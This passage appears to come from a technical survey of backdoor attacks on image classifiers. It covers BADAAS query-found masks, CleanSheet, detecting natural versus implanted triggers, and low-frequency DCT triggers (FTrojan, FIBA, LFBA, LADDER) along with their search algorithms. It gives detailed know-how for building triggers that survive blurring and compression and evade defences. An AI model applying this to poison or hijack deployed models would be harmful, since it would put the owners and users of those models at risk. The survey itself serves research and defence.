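The first experiment attacked a network with over 99% accuracy on MNIST digits. Cerreta and Costa looked for a mask that would make the network classify a handwritten A as "4" and a handwritten B as "8". On 2,000 letters set aside for testing, the best mask produced the intended digit 96.45% of the time.

The 50% accuracy expected from guessing between two letters is too low a baseline here, because the network may have separated them fairly well without any mask. An A looks rather like a 4, and a B like an 8. Cerreta and Costa do not report the network's accuracy on unmasked letters, so readers cannot tell how much the mask contributed.

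The second victim was a classifier from FalconsAI that labels pictures "normal" or "nsfw" (not safe for work). Cerreta and Costa gave it faces from a public dataset and tried to make its two answers reveal the person's ethnicity, age or sex. The masks could change brightness and colour, add a tint, compress a region or distort its shape. Each single-mask accuracy in this table is based on 500 faces, half from each group.

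| Task | Accuracy of three separate masks | Accuracy when the three vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black or white | 73%, 84%, 86% | 87% |
| Aged 25 or under, or over 25 | 65%, 64%, 64% | 68% |
| Male or female | 66%, 66%, 64% | 69% |

The results for age and sex are better than chance, but a single mask gets about one face in three wrong. As with the letters, there is no figure for unmasked pictures. It would also be useful to compare the results with a classifier trained directly on the same data, because the 7,000 labelled faces the attacker already has for the search may well be enough to train a better classifier without a victim.

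Cerreta and Costa suggest that the attacker gains by using someone else's resources and leaving the victim to take the blame. But finding one mask can take about 26 million queries, since the search tests 32 masks on 800 faces in each of up to 1,000 generations. This took around five hours on the researchers' own computer, while a remote service that handled 100 pictures a second would need about three days. Cerreta and Costa accept that limiting queries, or monitoring for many similar pictures, would probably make the attack much harder, but they did not test either.

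The masks were fairly robust. Small shifts, mild blurring, JPEG compression and brightness changes lowered accuracy by at most 2.1 percentage points, probably because the masks change whole regions and do not depend on fine detail.

Cerreta and Costa also suggest that the FalconsAI model may be biased, because all 12 masks made for the ethnicity task associated white faces with "nsfw". However, the published scoring formula assigns each group to a label before the search begins. If they used the same assignment every time, all 12 masks would have shown this association even with an unbiased model. Repeating the search with the labels swapped would be a fairer test.

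#### Whether the attack needs only queries

Cerreta and Costa call BADAAS "fully black-box" and describe the digit classifier as returning only labels, but the search uses the model's confidence in each label, so the experiments assume access to scores. The method could probably be adapted to count correct labels instead.

The saliency maps are a more serious problem. A saliency map shows how much each pixel affects the model's answer, and BADAAS uses one to decide which regions of a mask to alter most often. For this step, Cerreta and Costa cite a method by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman that calculates the gradient of a class score with respect to every pixel. Calculating this gradient requires the model's parameters, which their attacker is not supposed to have.

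An attacker could calculate the gradient on a surrogate model or estimate it by altering one pixel at a time, which would take around 50,000 queries for each picture of the size FalconsAI's model uses. Cerreta and Costa do not describe doing either. The search might work without the maps, since every region has some chance of being altered anyway, but an experiment without them is needed to support the claim that queries are enough.

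#### Whether it is a backdoor

Cerreta and Costa see a backdoor as essentially a hidden second task that serves the attacker. The owner of a hijacked model may not care whether somebody put that task there or found it, which is a reasonable argument for taking found weaknesses seriously. Tao and colleagues' definition also doesn't depend on where a weakness came from.

BADAAS doesn't fit even that broad definition. A trigger should produce the same chosen answer whatever the picture shows, but the BADAAS mask goes on every picture and is useful only if the answers differ. The attack also doesn't cause the model to misclassify anyone else's pictures. It is closer to adversarial reprogramming, in which Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein made an ImageNet classifier recognise handwritten digits by adding one pattern to every input. Cerreta and Costa acknowledge the similarity, but point out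 that reprogramming usually needs gradients and changes pixels individually. "Reprogramming by query" would be a more accurate name for what they are attempting.

### CleanSheet: a trigger from the training data

An attacker using CleanSheet, Ge and colleagues' attack, doesn't need to query the model or change its training data. They only need some of the pictures the victim trained on, or similar ones. This is realistic when a company trains on a public dataset such as ImageNet.

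Clean training images may give a model triggers without any poisoning. A model trained on photographs of elephants learns to associate tusks and trunks with the label "elephant", just as a poisoned model learns to associate a sticker with its target class. A patch that concentrates the typical features of elephants might therefore make the model classify almost any image as an elephant.

To make such a patch, the attacker trains several surrogate models with different architectures. After each pass through the data, the most accurate surrogate becomes the teacher, and the others learn from its probabilities as well as from the true labels. This is meant to stop them from overfitting. The attacker then adjusts the patch for each surrogate in turn and averages the results, looking for features that all the models use. Against one CIFAR-10 model, the ASR was 99.1% with both steps and 53.2% without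 them.

When the attacker had all the training data, the average ASR was 98.7% on CIFAR-10, 97.5% on CIFAR-100, 91.8% on road signs and 95.0% on house numbers. These averages cover 64 models, many with architectures that the attacker had not used as surrogates.

On ImageNet, where the attacker had only about a tenth of the data, Ge and colleagues report an average ASR of 70.3%, counting an attack as successful if the target label is among the model's five most likely answers. Under the usual definition, which requires the target label to come first, their figures for the 15 models average about 43% and range from 15% to 60%. When the attacker had access to the victim's model, the ASR against one of the 15 rose from 53.8% to 98.6%, so a powerful trigger existed that the attacker had not found using the surrogates.

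The attacker doesn't need the same images the victim used. When Ge and colleagues split each dataset in half between attacker and victim, the ASR was 93.9% on CIFAR-10 and 75.8% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 results were erratic, and one split in which the two sets partly overlapped gave only 39.1%. An attacker who can't query the victim's model couldn't foresee such a failure.

The most effective defence Ge and colleagues tested was adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately misleading pictures with the correct labels. Against seven CIFAR-100 models trained this way, the attack success rate was between 5.6% and 33.8%. But those models were only 57% to 69% accurate on clean pictures, while most models trained normally scored above 70%. Ge and colleagues also recommend keeping the training data secret, which is difficult for anyone who uses a well-known public dataset.

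### Whether anyone can tell the two kinds apart

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that a defender who makes no assumptions about the data or the attack cannot distinguish an implanted trigger from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto some of the cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. Models trained on these pictures became more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. Cats in hats are unusual, but a dataset nobody had tampered with could contain the same pictures, so a detector that looked only at the data could not distinguish the two datasets.

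Every defence relies on an assumption that an attacker can try to violate. For example, some defences assume that a trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger object, such as a hat. Others assume that poisoned pictures stand out in the model's internal representation, but attackers who know this can design pictures that don't.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. Let $g(k)$ be how well models recognise pictures with a certain feature, on average, when exactly $k$ of their training pictures contain it. The strength of the feature is the benefit of adding one more:

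$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k).$$

A successful trigger should be strong, since a few poisoned pictures are enough to teach it to a model. One defence therefore removes the training pictures that contain the strongest feature. If a natural feature is stronger than the implanted trigger, the reasoning goes, it would make an even better trigger, so the defence has no reason to prefer removing the implanted one.

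This makes sense if the aim is to make the model harder to exploit, but it does not show whether anybody tampered with the data. It could also remove useful pictures. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because one extra picture of it helps the model a lot.

*EX-RAY* (2021), an earlier and more optimistic paper, observes that triggers found in untampered models usually resemble the target class. In one ImageNet model, a trigger found for "junco", a small bird, appeared to have eyes and a beak. An implanted trigger can look like anything, so *EX-RAY* compares the features a trigger activates with those that normally distinguish the target class from the original one, and treats a mismatch as a sign of tampering.

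This test is useful, but it doesn't refute Khaddaj and colleagues, because it assumes something about what attackers do. Someone who implanted a trigger with bird-like features might pass the test. A better answer to their argument is that defenders may have information besides the pictures and labels. For example, it would be suspicious if records showed that every picture of a cat in a hat came from one contributor, even though nothing in the pictures themselves is suspicious.

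The problem affects real detectors. *EX-RAY* reports that in the second round of TrojAI, the US intelligence programme's detection contest, up to 40% of the 552 clean models had natural triggers that were hard to distinguish from implanted ones. Reese and colleagues later took each team's best detector and counted the clean models that at least half of the teams wrongly flagged. They found only two among the 72 test models in that round, although the share was between 4% and 14% in most of the others. A natural trigger evidently does not always cause a false alarm, at least with the best detectors.

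Reese and colleagues have not established that the wrongly flagged models contain natural triggers. In some rounds, these models had undergone stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. Adversarial training, which protected models against CleanSheet, may therefore also make a clean model more likely to be flagged as backdoored, though the evidence so far is only a correlation.

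## What makes a trigger low-frequency and why that protects it

An attacker who poisons data without seeing the victim's training process cannot know whether the victim will blur, shrink or compress pictures before classifying them. These steps may destroy a trigger made of fine detail. LFBA and LADDER instead hide the trigger in broad, gradual changes of brightness and colour, which most image processing leaves nearly intact.

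### Writing a picture as a sum of waves

A weighted sum of 32 fixed patterns can reproduce any row of 32 pixels exactly. The first pattern is flat. The second fades from light at one end to dark at the other, the third goes from light to dark and back, and the last alternates between light and dark at every pixel. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) finds the weights, known as coefficients.

A picture needs waves in two directions, so one colour channel of a 32 by 32 picture has 1,024 coefficients. For a square picture with $n$ pixels on each side, the wave with index $u$ has this value at pixel $i$, counting from 0:

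$$c_u(i) = N_u\cos\!\Big(\frac{\pi u}{n}\big(i+\tfrac12\big)\Big).$$

The constant $N_u$ is $\sqrt{1/n}$ when $u$ is 0 and $\sqrt{2/n}$ otherwise. In the version Liu and colleagues use, the coefficient of the wave with vertical index $u$ and horizontal index $v$ is

$$X_{uv} = \sum_{i,\,j} c_u(i)\;c_v(j)\;x_{ij}.$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the value of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies the picture by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the results, so the coefficient is large when the picture resembles the wave. The inverse DCT rebuilds the picture by adding the waves back together:

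$$x_{ij} = \sum_{u,\,v} c_u(i)\;c_v(j)\;X_{uv}.$$

The coefficients form a grid, with overall brightness at the top left, (0,0). Coefficients further right represent narrower vertical stripes, and those further down represent narrower horizontal bands. Along the diagonal, the stripes and bands combine into soft patches that shrink to a fine checkerboard at the bottom right. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) notes that natural images have most of their energy (roughly the sum of the squared coefficients) at low frequencies, near the top left. Skies, walls and faces vary gradually, while sharp edges and noise need higher frequencies.

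Qiao et al. and Liu et al. both confine their triggers to about 18.3% of the grid, at the top left. On a 32 by 32 image, that is a square with 13 or 14 coefficients on each side. The attacker changes only three coefficients in this square (three per colour channel in LADDER).

The 18.3% figure comes from research on adversarial examples. In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) used 299 by 299 pixel images and kept a 128 by 128 square of coefficients, which is about 18.3% of the total ($128^2/299^2 \approx 0.183$). They also tried squares with sides of 32, 64 and 256, so 18.3% is a convenient setting rather than a natural boundary between low and middle frequencies.

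### Why a small change to the spectrum is a small change to the pixels

The constants $N_u$ and $N_v$ make the DCT orthonormal, which means that it preserves distances. For a square picture, the DCT amounts to multiplying by a matrix $C$ on one side and its transpose on the other. The rows of $C$ are the scaled cosine waves. Each has length one and is at right angles to all the others, so $C^{\mathsf T}C$ is the identity matrix. For any change $d$ to the pixels,

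$$\lVert C d\, C^{\mathsf T}\rVert^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(C d^{\mathsf T} C^{\mathsf T} C\, d\, C^{\mathsf T}\big) = \mathrm{tr}\big(d^{\mathsf T} d\big) = \lVert d\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squares and $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. An attacker who limits the change to the coefficients therefore limits the change to the pixels by exactly the same amount. Liu and colleagues prove this because it lets them keep both small by minimising a single number.

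Suppose the attacker adds 0.5 to one coefficient of a 32 by 32 picture, which is the most that Qiao and colleagues allow on CIFAR-10. If neither index is zero, $N_u N_v$ is $2/32$, or $1/16$. The inverse DCT multiplies the 0.5 by $1/16$ and by two cosines, which are never larger than 1, so no pixel changes by more than about 0.031, or roughly 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. The root-mean-square change is only $0.5/32$, or about 4 grey levels, because the distance of 0.5 is spread over 1,024 pixels. Changing a single pixel by the same distance would move it halfway from black to white.

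Qiao and colleagues print constants half as large in each direction, which would make a coefficient change of 0.5 correspond to a pixel change four times as large. But they also state that distances are the same in both domains, which is true only with the constants above.

The attacks' final triggers are fainter than this limit. Liu and colleagues measured an average distance of 0.32 between clean and triggered CIFAR-10 images. This is a root-mean-square change of about 1.5 grey levels across the 3,072 values in a colour image.

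Changes at the same distance from the original image can still differ in visibility, however. When Sharma and colleagues limited changes to 16 grey levels per pixel, people could see the low-frequency ones but not those unrestricted in frequency, so a low-frequency trigger has to be faint to stay hidden.

The DCT is also linear, so adding a fixed set of amounts $\delta$ to the coefficients has a simple effect on the pixels. Writing $\mathcal{D}$ for the DCT,

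$$x' = \mathcal{D}^{-1}\big(\mathcal{D}(x)+\delta\big) = x + \mathcal{D}^{-1}(\delta).$$

The second term does not depend on the picture, so an LFBA or LADDER trigger is the same faint overlay on every picture, apart from rounding and pixels already at minimum or maximum brightness. The smoothness of this overlay protects the trigger.

### What blurring and compression do to a wave

A 3 by 3 mean filter, one of the simplest blurs, replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. Averaging over three pixels vertically and then three horizontally gives the same result, so we only need to work out the filter's effect in one direction.

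Along a line of 32 pixels, the wave with index $u$ has the value $w_i = \cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{64}$ at pixel $i$. The angle increases by $\pi u/32$ from each pixel to the next. Since $\cos(a-b)+\cos(a+b)=2\cos a\cos b$,

$$\frac{w_{i-1}+w_i+w_{i+1}}{3} \;=\; \frac{1+2\cos(\pi u/32)}{3}\; w_i .$$

The filter keeps the wave's shape and multiplies its height by a constant. This also holds at the borders if the filter repeats the outermost pixels. For a wave with indices $(u,v)$, the filter multiplies the height by one such constant for each direction.

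For the slow wave (3,3), $\cos(3\pi/32)$ is 0.957, so the factor is 0.971 in each direction and 0.943 overall. For the fast wave (28,28), $\cos(28\pi/32)$ is −0.924, so the factor is −0.283 in each direction and 0.080 overall. If a trigger changes pixels by up to 8 grey levels, blurring reduces that maximum to 7.5 for the slow wave and to less than one for the fast wave.

One full cycle of the slow wave is about 21 pixels long, so three neighbouring pixels have nearly the same value and averaging them barely changes the wave. The fast wave completes a cycle in little more than two pixels, so averaging largely cancels its light and dark parts.

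JPEG compression also distinguishes slow waves from fast ones, but through rounding. It applies the DCT to blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are generally larger for fast waves. For example, a trigger might add 12 to the coefficients of a fast wave and a slow wave. If the fast wave's natural coefficient is 2 and its step is 40, the total of 14 rounds to zero and the trigger disappears. If the slow wave's natural coefficient is 100 and its step is 4, the total of 112 is exactly 28 steps, so decoding restores it and the trigger survives.

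*Checkerboard* (2026) illustrates the difference with a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10. Its default trigger varies at the scale of single pixels, and JPEG compression at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 1%, however strong the attacker made the trigger at test time. A coarser version of the same pattern still worked under milder compression. Removing the highest frequencies with the DCT also suppressed the default trigger, but the coarser one was much more robust.

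*Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) found that compressing the poisoned images before training can also damage an invisible trigger so badly that the model never learns it. In the proposed remedy, the attacker uses image formats that can allocate more data to chosen regions, and so controls where compression damages the image. This remedy does not depend on low frequencies.

Before anyone applied the idea to backdoors, *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) hypothesised that low-frequency changes would get past denoising, because denoising does not usually affect low frequencies. Sharma and colleagues later tested this on a 2017 competition's winning defence, which cleaned each image with a trained denoiser before passing it to a model trained to resist adversarial examples. Low-frequency attacks succeeded as often with the denoiser as without it. These attacks were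 adversarial examples, not backdoors, but a denoiser that misses a low-frequency pattern in one kind of attack has no obvious reason to remove it in the other.

### From high-frequency triggers to low-frequency ones

Researchers first turned to frequencies mainly to make triggers harder to notice. *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (2023) credits *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) with starting this line of work. Many triggers that are hard to see in an image leave an obvious trace in its high-frequency coefficients, so the 2021 paper smoothed its trigger with a low-pass filter, which removes high frequencies.

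Later that year, *Backdoor Attack through Frequency Domain* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2021) introduced FTrojan, which used higher frequencies. The attacker converts each picture from red, green and blue to one brightness channel and two colour channels, and changes only the colour channels because people are less sensitive to small changes there. The attacker then divides these channels into blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, takes the DCT of each block, adds a fixed amount to the coefficients (15,15) and (31,31), and converts everything back. Across five datasets, ASR averaged 98.78%, and clean accuracy fell by an average of 0.56 percentage points.

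Wang and colleagues knew that a low-pass filter could erase high-frequency waves and that low-frequency waves would resist it, but they worried that a strong low-frequency wave would be visible. They compromised by pairing a middle frequency with a high one. The mean-filter formula suggests that this pairing gives little protection, since a 3 by 3 blur would leave about 16% of the (15,15) wave and 11% of the (31,31) wave.

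FIBA does use low frequencies. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *FIBA*, designed it for medical images, including tasks such as outlining a tumour, where a model has to label every pixel and a trigger that damages local structure can spoil the attack. It uses the Fourier transform, a close relative of the DCT that gives each wave an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (the position of its crests). The phase carries much of a picture's layout, so the attacker leaves it unchanged and alters only the amplitudes. In a small low-frequency region, the new amplitude is

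$$A' = (1-\alpha)\,A_x + \alpha\,A_t ,$$

where $A_x$ comes from the original picture and $A_t$ from a separate trigger image, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the blend. Outside the region the amplitudes stay as they were. Feng and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.15 for photographs of skin lesions. The region spans a fifth of the spectrum in each direction, or 4% of it. With a poison rate of 10%, the ASR was 99.53%, and clean accuracy was 85.43%, compared with 86.15% for an unpoisoned model.

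Blending any other photograph into a picture in the same way would also change the picture's low frequencies and might set off the backdoor by accident. To prevent this, Feng and colleagues also trained the model on correctly labeled pictures blended with other images, so that only the chosen trigger image would work.

FIBA's trigger is less faint than LADDER's. Liu and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.84 between clean and FIBA-triggered CIFAR-10 images, almost six times LADDER's. FIBA's blending changes every amplitude in the region, whereas LFBA and LADDER search for the best few coefficients and change only those.

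### Ease of learning against survival

Low-frequency waves survive blurring, but a model may not learn them as easily. Wang and colleagues tested FTrojan with one wave at a time, always at the same strength. This table lists some of their results without filtering, alongside the share of each wave that a 3 by 3 mean filter would leave according to the formula above.

| Wave | Share left by a 3 by 3 mean filter | ASR on CIFAR-10, unfiltered | ASR on road signs, unfiltered |
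| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (4,4) | 90% | 70.9% | 44.7% |
| (8,8) | 65% | 13.7% | 77.1% |
| (12,12) | 35% | 90.4% | 96.7% |
| (20,20) | 0.6% | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| (24,24) | 2% | 99.6% | 94.3% |
| (28,28) | 8% | 99.9% | 98.7% |

The waves that survive filtering best are mostly the ones the models learned worst, and they also reduced clean accuracy more. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 82.8% with the (8,8) trigger and 87.0% with the (28,28) trigger, compared with 87.1% for an unpoisoned model. The low-frequency results are erratic, however. The (8,8) wave almost completely failed on CIFAR-10 but did much better than (4,4) on road signs. An attacker who picked a low-frequency wave by hand could easily choose one that works poorly, which is a good reason to search for the trigger instead.

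A likely explanation is that low frequencies are already strong in ordinary pictures and vary widely between them. Suppose one coefficient typically differs by 2 between pictures and another by 0.05. Adding 0.5 to the first is hard to distinguish from natural variation, but the same change to the second is ten times its typical difference. Liu and colleagues point out that the strength of natural low frequencies helps hide a small change. That strength also makes the change harder for a model to pick out in training.

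The attacker can compensate by making the trigger stronger or changing more coefficients. When Qiao and colleagues limited each change to 0.1 on road signs, the ASR was 77% with one coefficient and 92.8% with four. At a limit of 0.01, it fell below 20%. At a limit of 1, changing one coefficient gave an ASR of nearly 100%, but the trigger was easier to notice in the spectrum.

These results don't show how much of LADDER's robustness comes from low frequencies and how much from its search. Liu and colleagues separated the two by using unoptimised random noise as a trigger on CIFAR-10. They placed a 3 by 3 block of noise among the low, middle or high frequencies, then scaled it up to two and four times its original size. In this table, size is the distance defined earlier, and each cell gives the ASR on unprocessed pictures, then the average ASR after blurring, denoising, JPEG compression and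 brightness changes.

| Size of the noise | Low frequencies | Middle frequencies | High frequencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 86.1%, then 81.5% | 100.0%, then 30.7% | 100.0%, then 30.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.9%, then 91.7% | 100.0%, then 31.5% | 100.0%, then 33.3% |
| 1.0 | 99.0%, then 96.9% | 100.0%, then 32.1% | 100.0%, then 42.4% |

At the smallest size, moving the noise from high to low frequencies lowered ASR by about 14 percentage points on unprocessed images but raised it by about 51 points after processing. Frequency also mattered far more than size. After processing, high-frequency noise of size 1.0 had a much lower ASR than low-frequency noise a quarter of that size.

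This is good evidence that low frequencies protect a trigger even without any search, but Liu and colleagues give only one figure for each condition and don't show how much it would vary with different noise. A single average can also hide large differences between, say, compression and a change in brightness. A trigger that fails on one picture in seven is noticeably less reliable than one that never fails, although they describe the effect of position on the unprocessed ASR as modest. Doubling the size of the noise removed most of that disadvantage but made the trigger more visible. The optimised LFBA and LADDER triggers need a separate test against each kind of processing.

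### Limits of the protection

Whether a wave counts as slow depends on the filter. A 5 by 5 mean filter leaves 84% of the (3,3) wave, not much less than a 3 by 3 filter does, but it leaves only 23% of the (8,8) wave, compared with 65% for the 3 by 3 filter. Even a 3 by 3 filter removes about 70% of a wave at the far corner of the region that Qiao and colleagues call low-frequency. Wang and colleagues classify (12,12), which lies inside that region, as a middle frequency. LADDER has an additional objective that moves its trigger towards the top-left corner, where the protection is strongest.

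How much of a trigger survives filtering also depends on the picture's resolution. At 224 by 224 pixels, one cycle of the (28,28) wave is 16 pixels long, and a 3 by 3 mean filter leaves 90% of the wave. If the victim shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 pixels before filtering, the wave keeps the same number of cycles, so each is only about 2.3 pixels long, and the filter leaves 8%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's input size therefore has a reason to use the lowest-frequency waves. FTrojan's indices can't be compared with LFBA's on large pictures, because FTrojan counts waves within blocks of 32 by 32 pixels.

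Sharma and colleagues found that restricting adversarial examples to low frequencies made them more effective against defended ImageNet models but less effective on CIFAR-10, which they attributed to the narrow range of frequencies in such small pictures. An attack with full knowledge of a defended CIFAR-10 model succeeded 54.6% of the time when it could use all 32 by 32 coefficients, but 26.5% of the time when it could use only the lowest-frequency 4 by 4. This result does not carry over directly to backdoor attacks, where the attacker has the advantage that the victim's model learns to respond to the trigger. Still, much of the evidence for low-frequency backdoors comes from 32 by 32 pictures, and Sharma and colleagues' 18.3% figure was not designed for that size.

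A defender could also filter out the slow waves, but they carry most of the picture. Removing them all would take away the overall brightness and broad shapes, and leave little besides edges and texture. Even removing fast waves can hurt accuracy. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter, a weighted version of the mean filter, lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.1% to 69.7%.

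An adaptive defender, who designs the defence around how the attack works, might do better. A defender who knew which three coefficients the attacker had changed could set them to zero in every picture and lose very little, since each channel has 1,021 others. But the attacker keeps that choice secret, and a region of about 188 coefficients contains more than a million possible sets of three.

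## Searching for a trigger without gradients

LFBA and LADDER both hide a trigger in a few of an image's low-frequency components, so the attacker has to decide which components to change and by how much. Choosing by hand is risky because a component that works well on one dataset can fail on another, and an attacker who can't query the victim's model wouldn't find out in advance. Both attacks therefore test many candidate triggers on a surrogate model.

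### What the attacker searches, and why on a surrogate

A candidate trigger is a short list of changes, for example "add 0.2 to coefficient (1,2), subtract 0.15 from (3,0) and add 0.1 to (2,2)". LADDER chooses three coefficients in each colour channel. A 32 by 32 picture has over a million possible sets per channel, so there are more than $10^{18}$ combinations across the channels, not counting the different amounts.

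The attacker can easily calculate a candidate's size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared amounts (0.27 in this example), and can estimate from its positions how well it should withstand blurring. The attack success rate (ASR) cannot be calculated this way because it depends on what a network learns from the poisoned pictures. To measure it, the attacker has to train the surrogate a little further on each candidate, since starting from scratch every time would take far too long.

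The attacker owns the surrogate and could calculate gradients on it, but gradients are awkward for this search. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, and moving from coefficient (3,3) to (3,4) is a discrete jump. The attacker also wants to know how well the surrogate will respond to a trigger after training on it, so an exact gradient would have to account for every training step. A method that needs only a score for each candidate avoids both problems. The query-only searches for found triggers work similarly but test candidates on the victim's model.

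Liu and colleagues did try a gradient method on CIFAR-10, with a trigger made of pixels. It minimised a weighted sum of the training loss and the squared size of the trigger, adjusting the trigger and the model in turn. As they put more weight on the loss, the attack became more effective and the trigger larger. Most of the change occurred between weights of 0.425 and 0.475, and at 0.45 the results varied widely over ten repetitions. An attacker would therefore have to find a weight within a narrow range, and success would still depend partly on chance.

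This is evidence against one simple gradient method, but weaker evidence against gradients in general. Comparing this pixel trigger with LADDER changes the kind of trigger as well as the kind of search. In a longer version of the paper, Liu and colleagues also report poor results from a gradient search directly on the frequencies.

### LFBA: one score and simulated annealing

LFBA gives each candidate a single score, and a lower score is better. Let $\nu$ be the positions of the changed coefficients, $\delta$ the amounts, $f^{s}$ the surrogate and $P$ the set of poisoned pictures. The search looks for

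$$\min_{\delta,\,\nu}\;\; \sum_{x'\in P} \ell\big(y_t,\, f^{s}(x')\big) \;+\; \lVert\delta\rVert \qquad\text{with } |\delta_i|\le\epsilon .$$

The sum is small when the surrogate has learned to give triggered pictures the target label $y_t$. The second term is the size of the trigger, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any one coefficient can change. Qiao and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 for MNIST, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and road signs, and 1.5 for two datasets of 64 by 64 pictures.

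The relative influence of the loss and size terms depends on whether the program sums or averages the loss over the poisoned pictures. With 2,500 poisoned pictures, lowering the average loss from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the sum by 25. Three changes of at most 0.5 have a combined size of at most 0.87, so the size term would hardly ever affect the choice of trigger. If the program averages the loss, the same improvement lowers the total by only 0.01, and the size term dominates. Qiao and colleagues print a sum without a weight, which on a literal reading gives stealth very little influence.

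#### How simulated annealing works

To find a good candidate, Qiao and colleagues use simulated annealing, which takes its name from the slow cooling of hot metal. In the textbook form, the search keeps one current solution and repeatedly proposes a small change to it. It always accepts an improvement. If the change makes the score worse by an amount $\Delta$, the search accepts it with probability

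$$e^{-\Delta/T},$$

where $T$ is a number called the temperature. Suppose a change makes the score worse by 0.2. The search accepts it 82% of the time at a temperature of 1, 14% of the time at 0.1, and almost never at 0.01. The temperature starts high and falls gradually, so the search wanders at first and later settles down.

Accepting worse candidates helps the search escape from dead ends. For example, if the current trigger uses the (3,3) wave, every small adjustment might worsen the score, even though a very different trigger would score much better. A search that accepted only improvements would then keep the current trigger.

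A cooling schedule sets how fast the temperature falls. In LFBA, each step removes a fixed fraction $\alpha$ of it, so after $k$ steps

$$T_k = T_0\,(1-\alpha)^k ,$$

and the search stops when this falls below a final value. For instance, a search that cools from 1 to 0.01 and loses a tenth at each step passes through 44 temperatures. If it tests five candidates at each, it trains the surrogate 220 times. These numbers are only an illustration, since the 2024 preprint of LFBA gives neither the temperatures nor the cooling factor, and no running time.

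#### The algorithm as printed

The step-by-step algorithm in the preprint differs from textbook simulated annealing in important ways. It draws each candidate's positions and amounts at random instead of modifying the current trigger. It compares each candidate with the best one so far and has no rule for accepting a worse one. The falling temperature affects only how long the search runs.

The comparison in the printed algorithm is also reversed. Qiao and colleagues aim to minimise the score, but the algorithm keeps a candidate when its score is higher than the best so far, so as printed it would select the worst triggers. This is probably a misprint, because the accompanying text describes keeping the better trigger and the final triggers are both faint and effective.

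With the comparison reversed, the printed procedure is a random search that keeps its best result. The description in the text is looser and mentions "offspring", which suggests that new candidates might be variations of old ones. Qiao and colleagues still describe the method as simulated annealing in the abstract of the 2025 conference version. The preprint's pseudocode may simplify what the program did, which readers can check in the source code that Qiao and Liu (2025) released as *Code for the publication "Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm"*.

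Random search may be a reasonable choice unless good triggers are rare. If a share $q$ of all candidates is good enough, the chance of finding at least one of them in $N$ independent draws is $1-(1-q)^N$. For example, if one candidate in 20 is good enough, 60 draws will find one about 95% of the time, however many candidates there are in total.

### LADDER: three scores and a population

LADDER keeps the attacker's aims separate. Each candidate gets three scores, all of which should be low:

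- **Effectiveness** is the surrogate's loss on clean and triggered pictures after it has trained on the trigger.
- **Size** is $\lVert\delta\rVert$, as in LFBA.
- **Position** measures how far the changed coefficients lie from the top-left corner of the grid, where the slowest waves are.

Liu and colleagues compute the position score by adding up the indices of the changed coefficients and taking the length of the resulting vector. For example, three changes at (2,2) add up to (6,6), which has a length of about 8.5.

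A surrogate trained only on triggered pictures labelled "horse" can reach a low loss by predicting "horse" for every picture, whatever the trigger. Including clean pictures in the effectiveness score penalises this. LADDER's formula includes them, while LFBA's score covers only triggered pictures. However, the step-by-step version of LADDER's algorithm mentions only the poisoned set at this point.

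#### Comparing candidates that are good at different things

Two triggers can't always be ranked on three scores, because each may be better on a different score. LADDER therefore uses the standard idea of dominance, where one trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one.

| Trigger | Loss | Size | Position |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.05 | 0.6 | 8 |
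| B | 0.20 | 0.3 | 8 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.5 | 10 |

B dominates C because it has a lower loss, a smaller size and a better position. A has a lower loss than B but is twice as large, so neither dominates the other. A doesn't dominate C either, since C is slightly smaller. Nothing dominates A or B, so non-dominated sorting puts them in the top group and C in the next. With more triggers, the procedure removes the top group and repeats the comparison on the rest.

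This method can keep extreme candidates even if they don't work. A trigger of size 0.01 might have no effect on any model, but it would stay in the top group as long as no other trigger was as small. Liu and colleagues address this by setting preferred values of 90% for ASR, 0.4 for size, and 8 for the position score on 32 by 32 images or 12 on 64 by 64 images.

#### One generation of the search

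The search starts with ten random triggers. To score one, the attacker poisons a subset of the training data with it, trains the surrogate on that data for 20 passes and records the loss.

Next, the search makes ten new triggers from the old ones. Crossover swaps a component between two triggers, such as the amount added to one coefficient, and mutation randomly shifts an amount or a position. The search then scores the new triggers and keeps ten of the 20 it now has. It starts with the top group from the sorting and keeps whole groups as long as they fit. If the top group has six triggers and the next has seven, the search keeps the six and fills the remaining four places with whichever of the other 14 triggers are closest to the preferred values.

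The search runs for 20 generations by default. The attacker then poisons the dataset with the trigger whose scores are closest to the best value found for each score. In a 50-generation test, most triggers ended up in or near the preferred region, while ordinary non-dominated sorting left them spread over a much wider range, including many useless ones.

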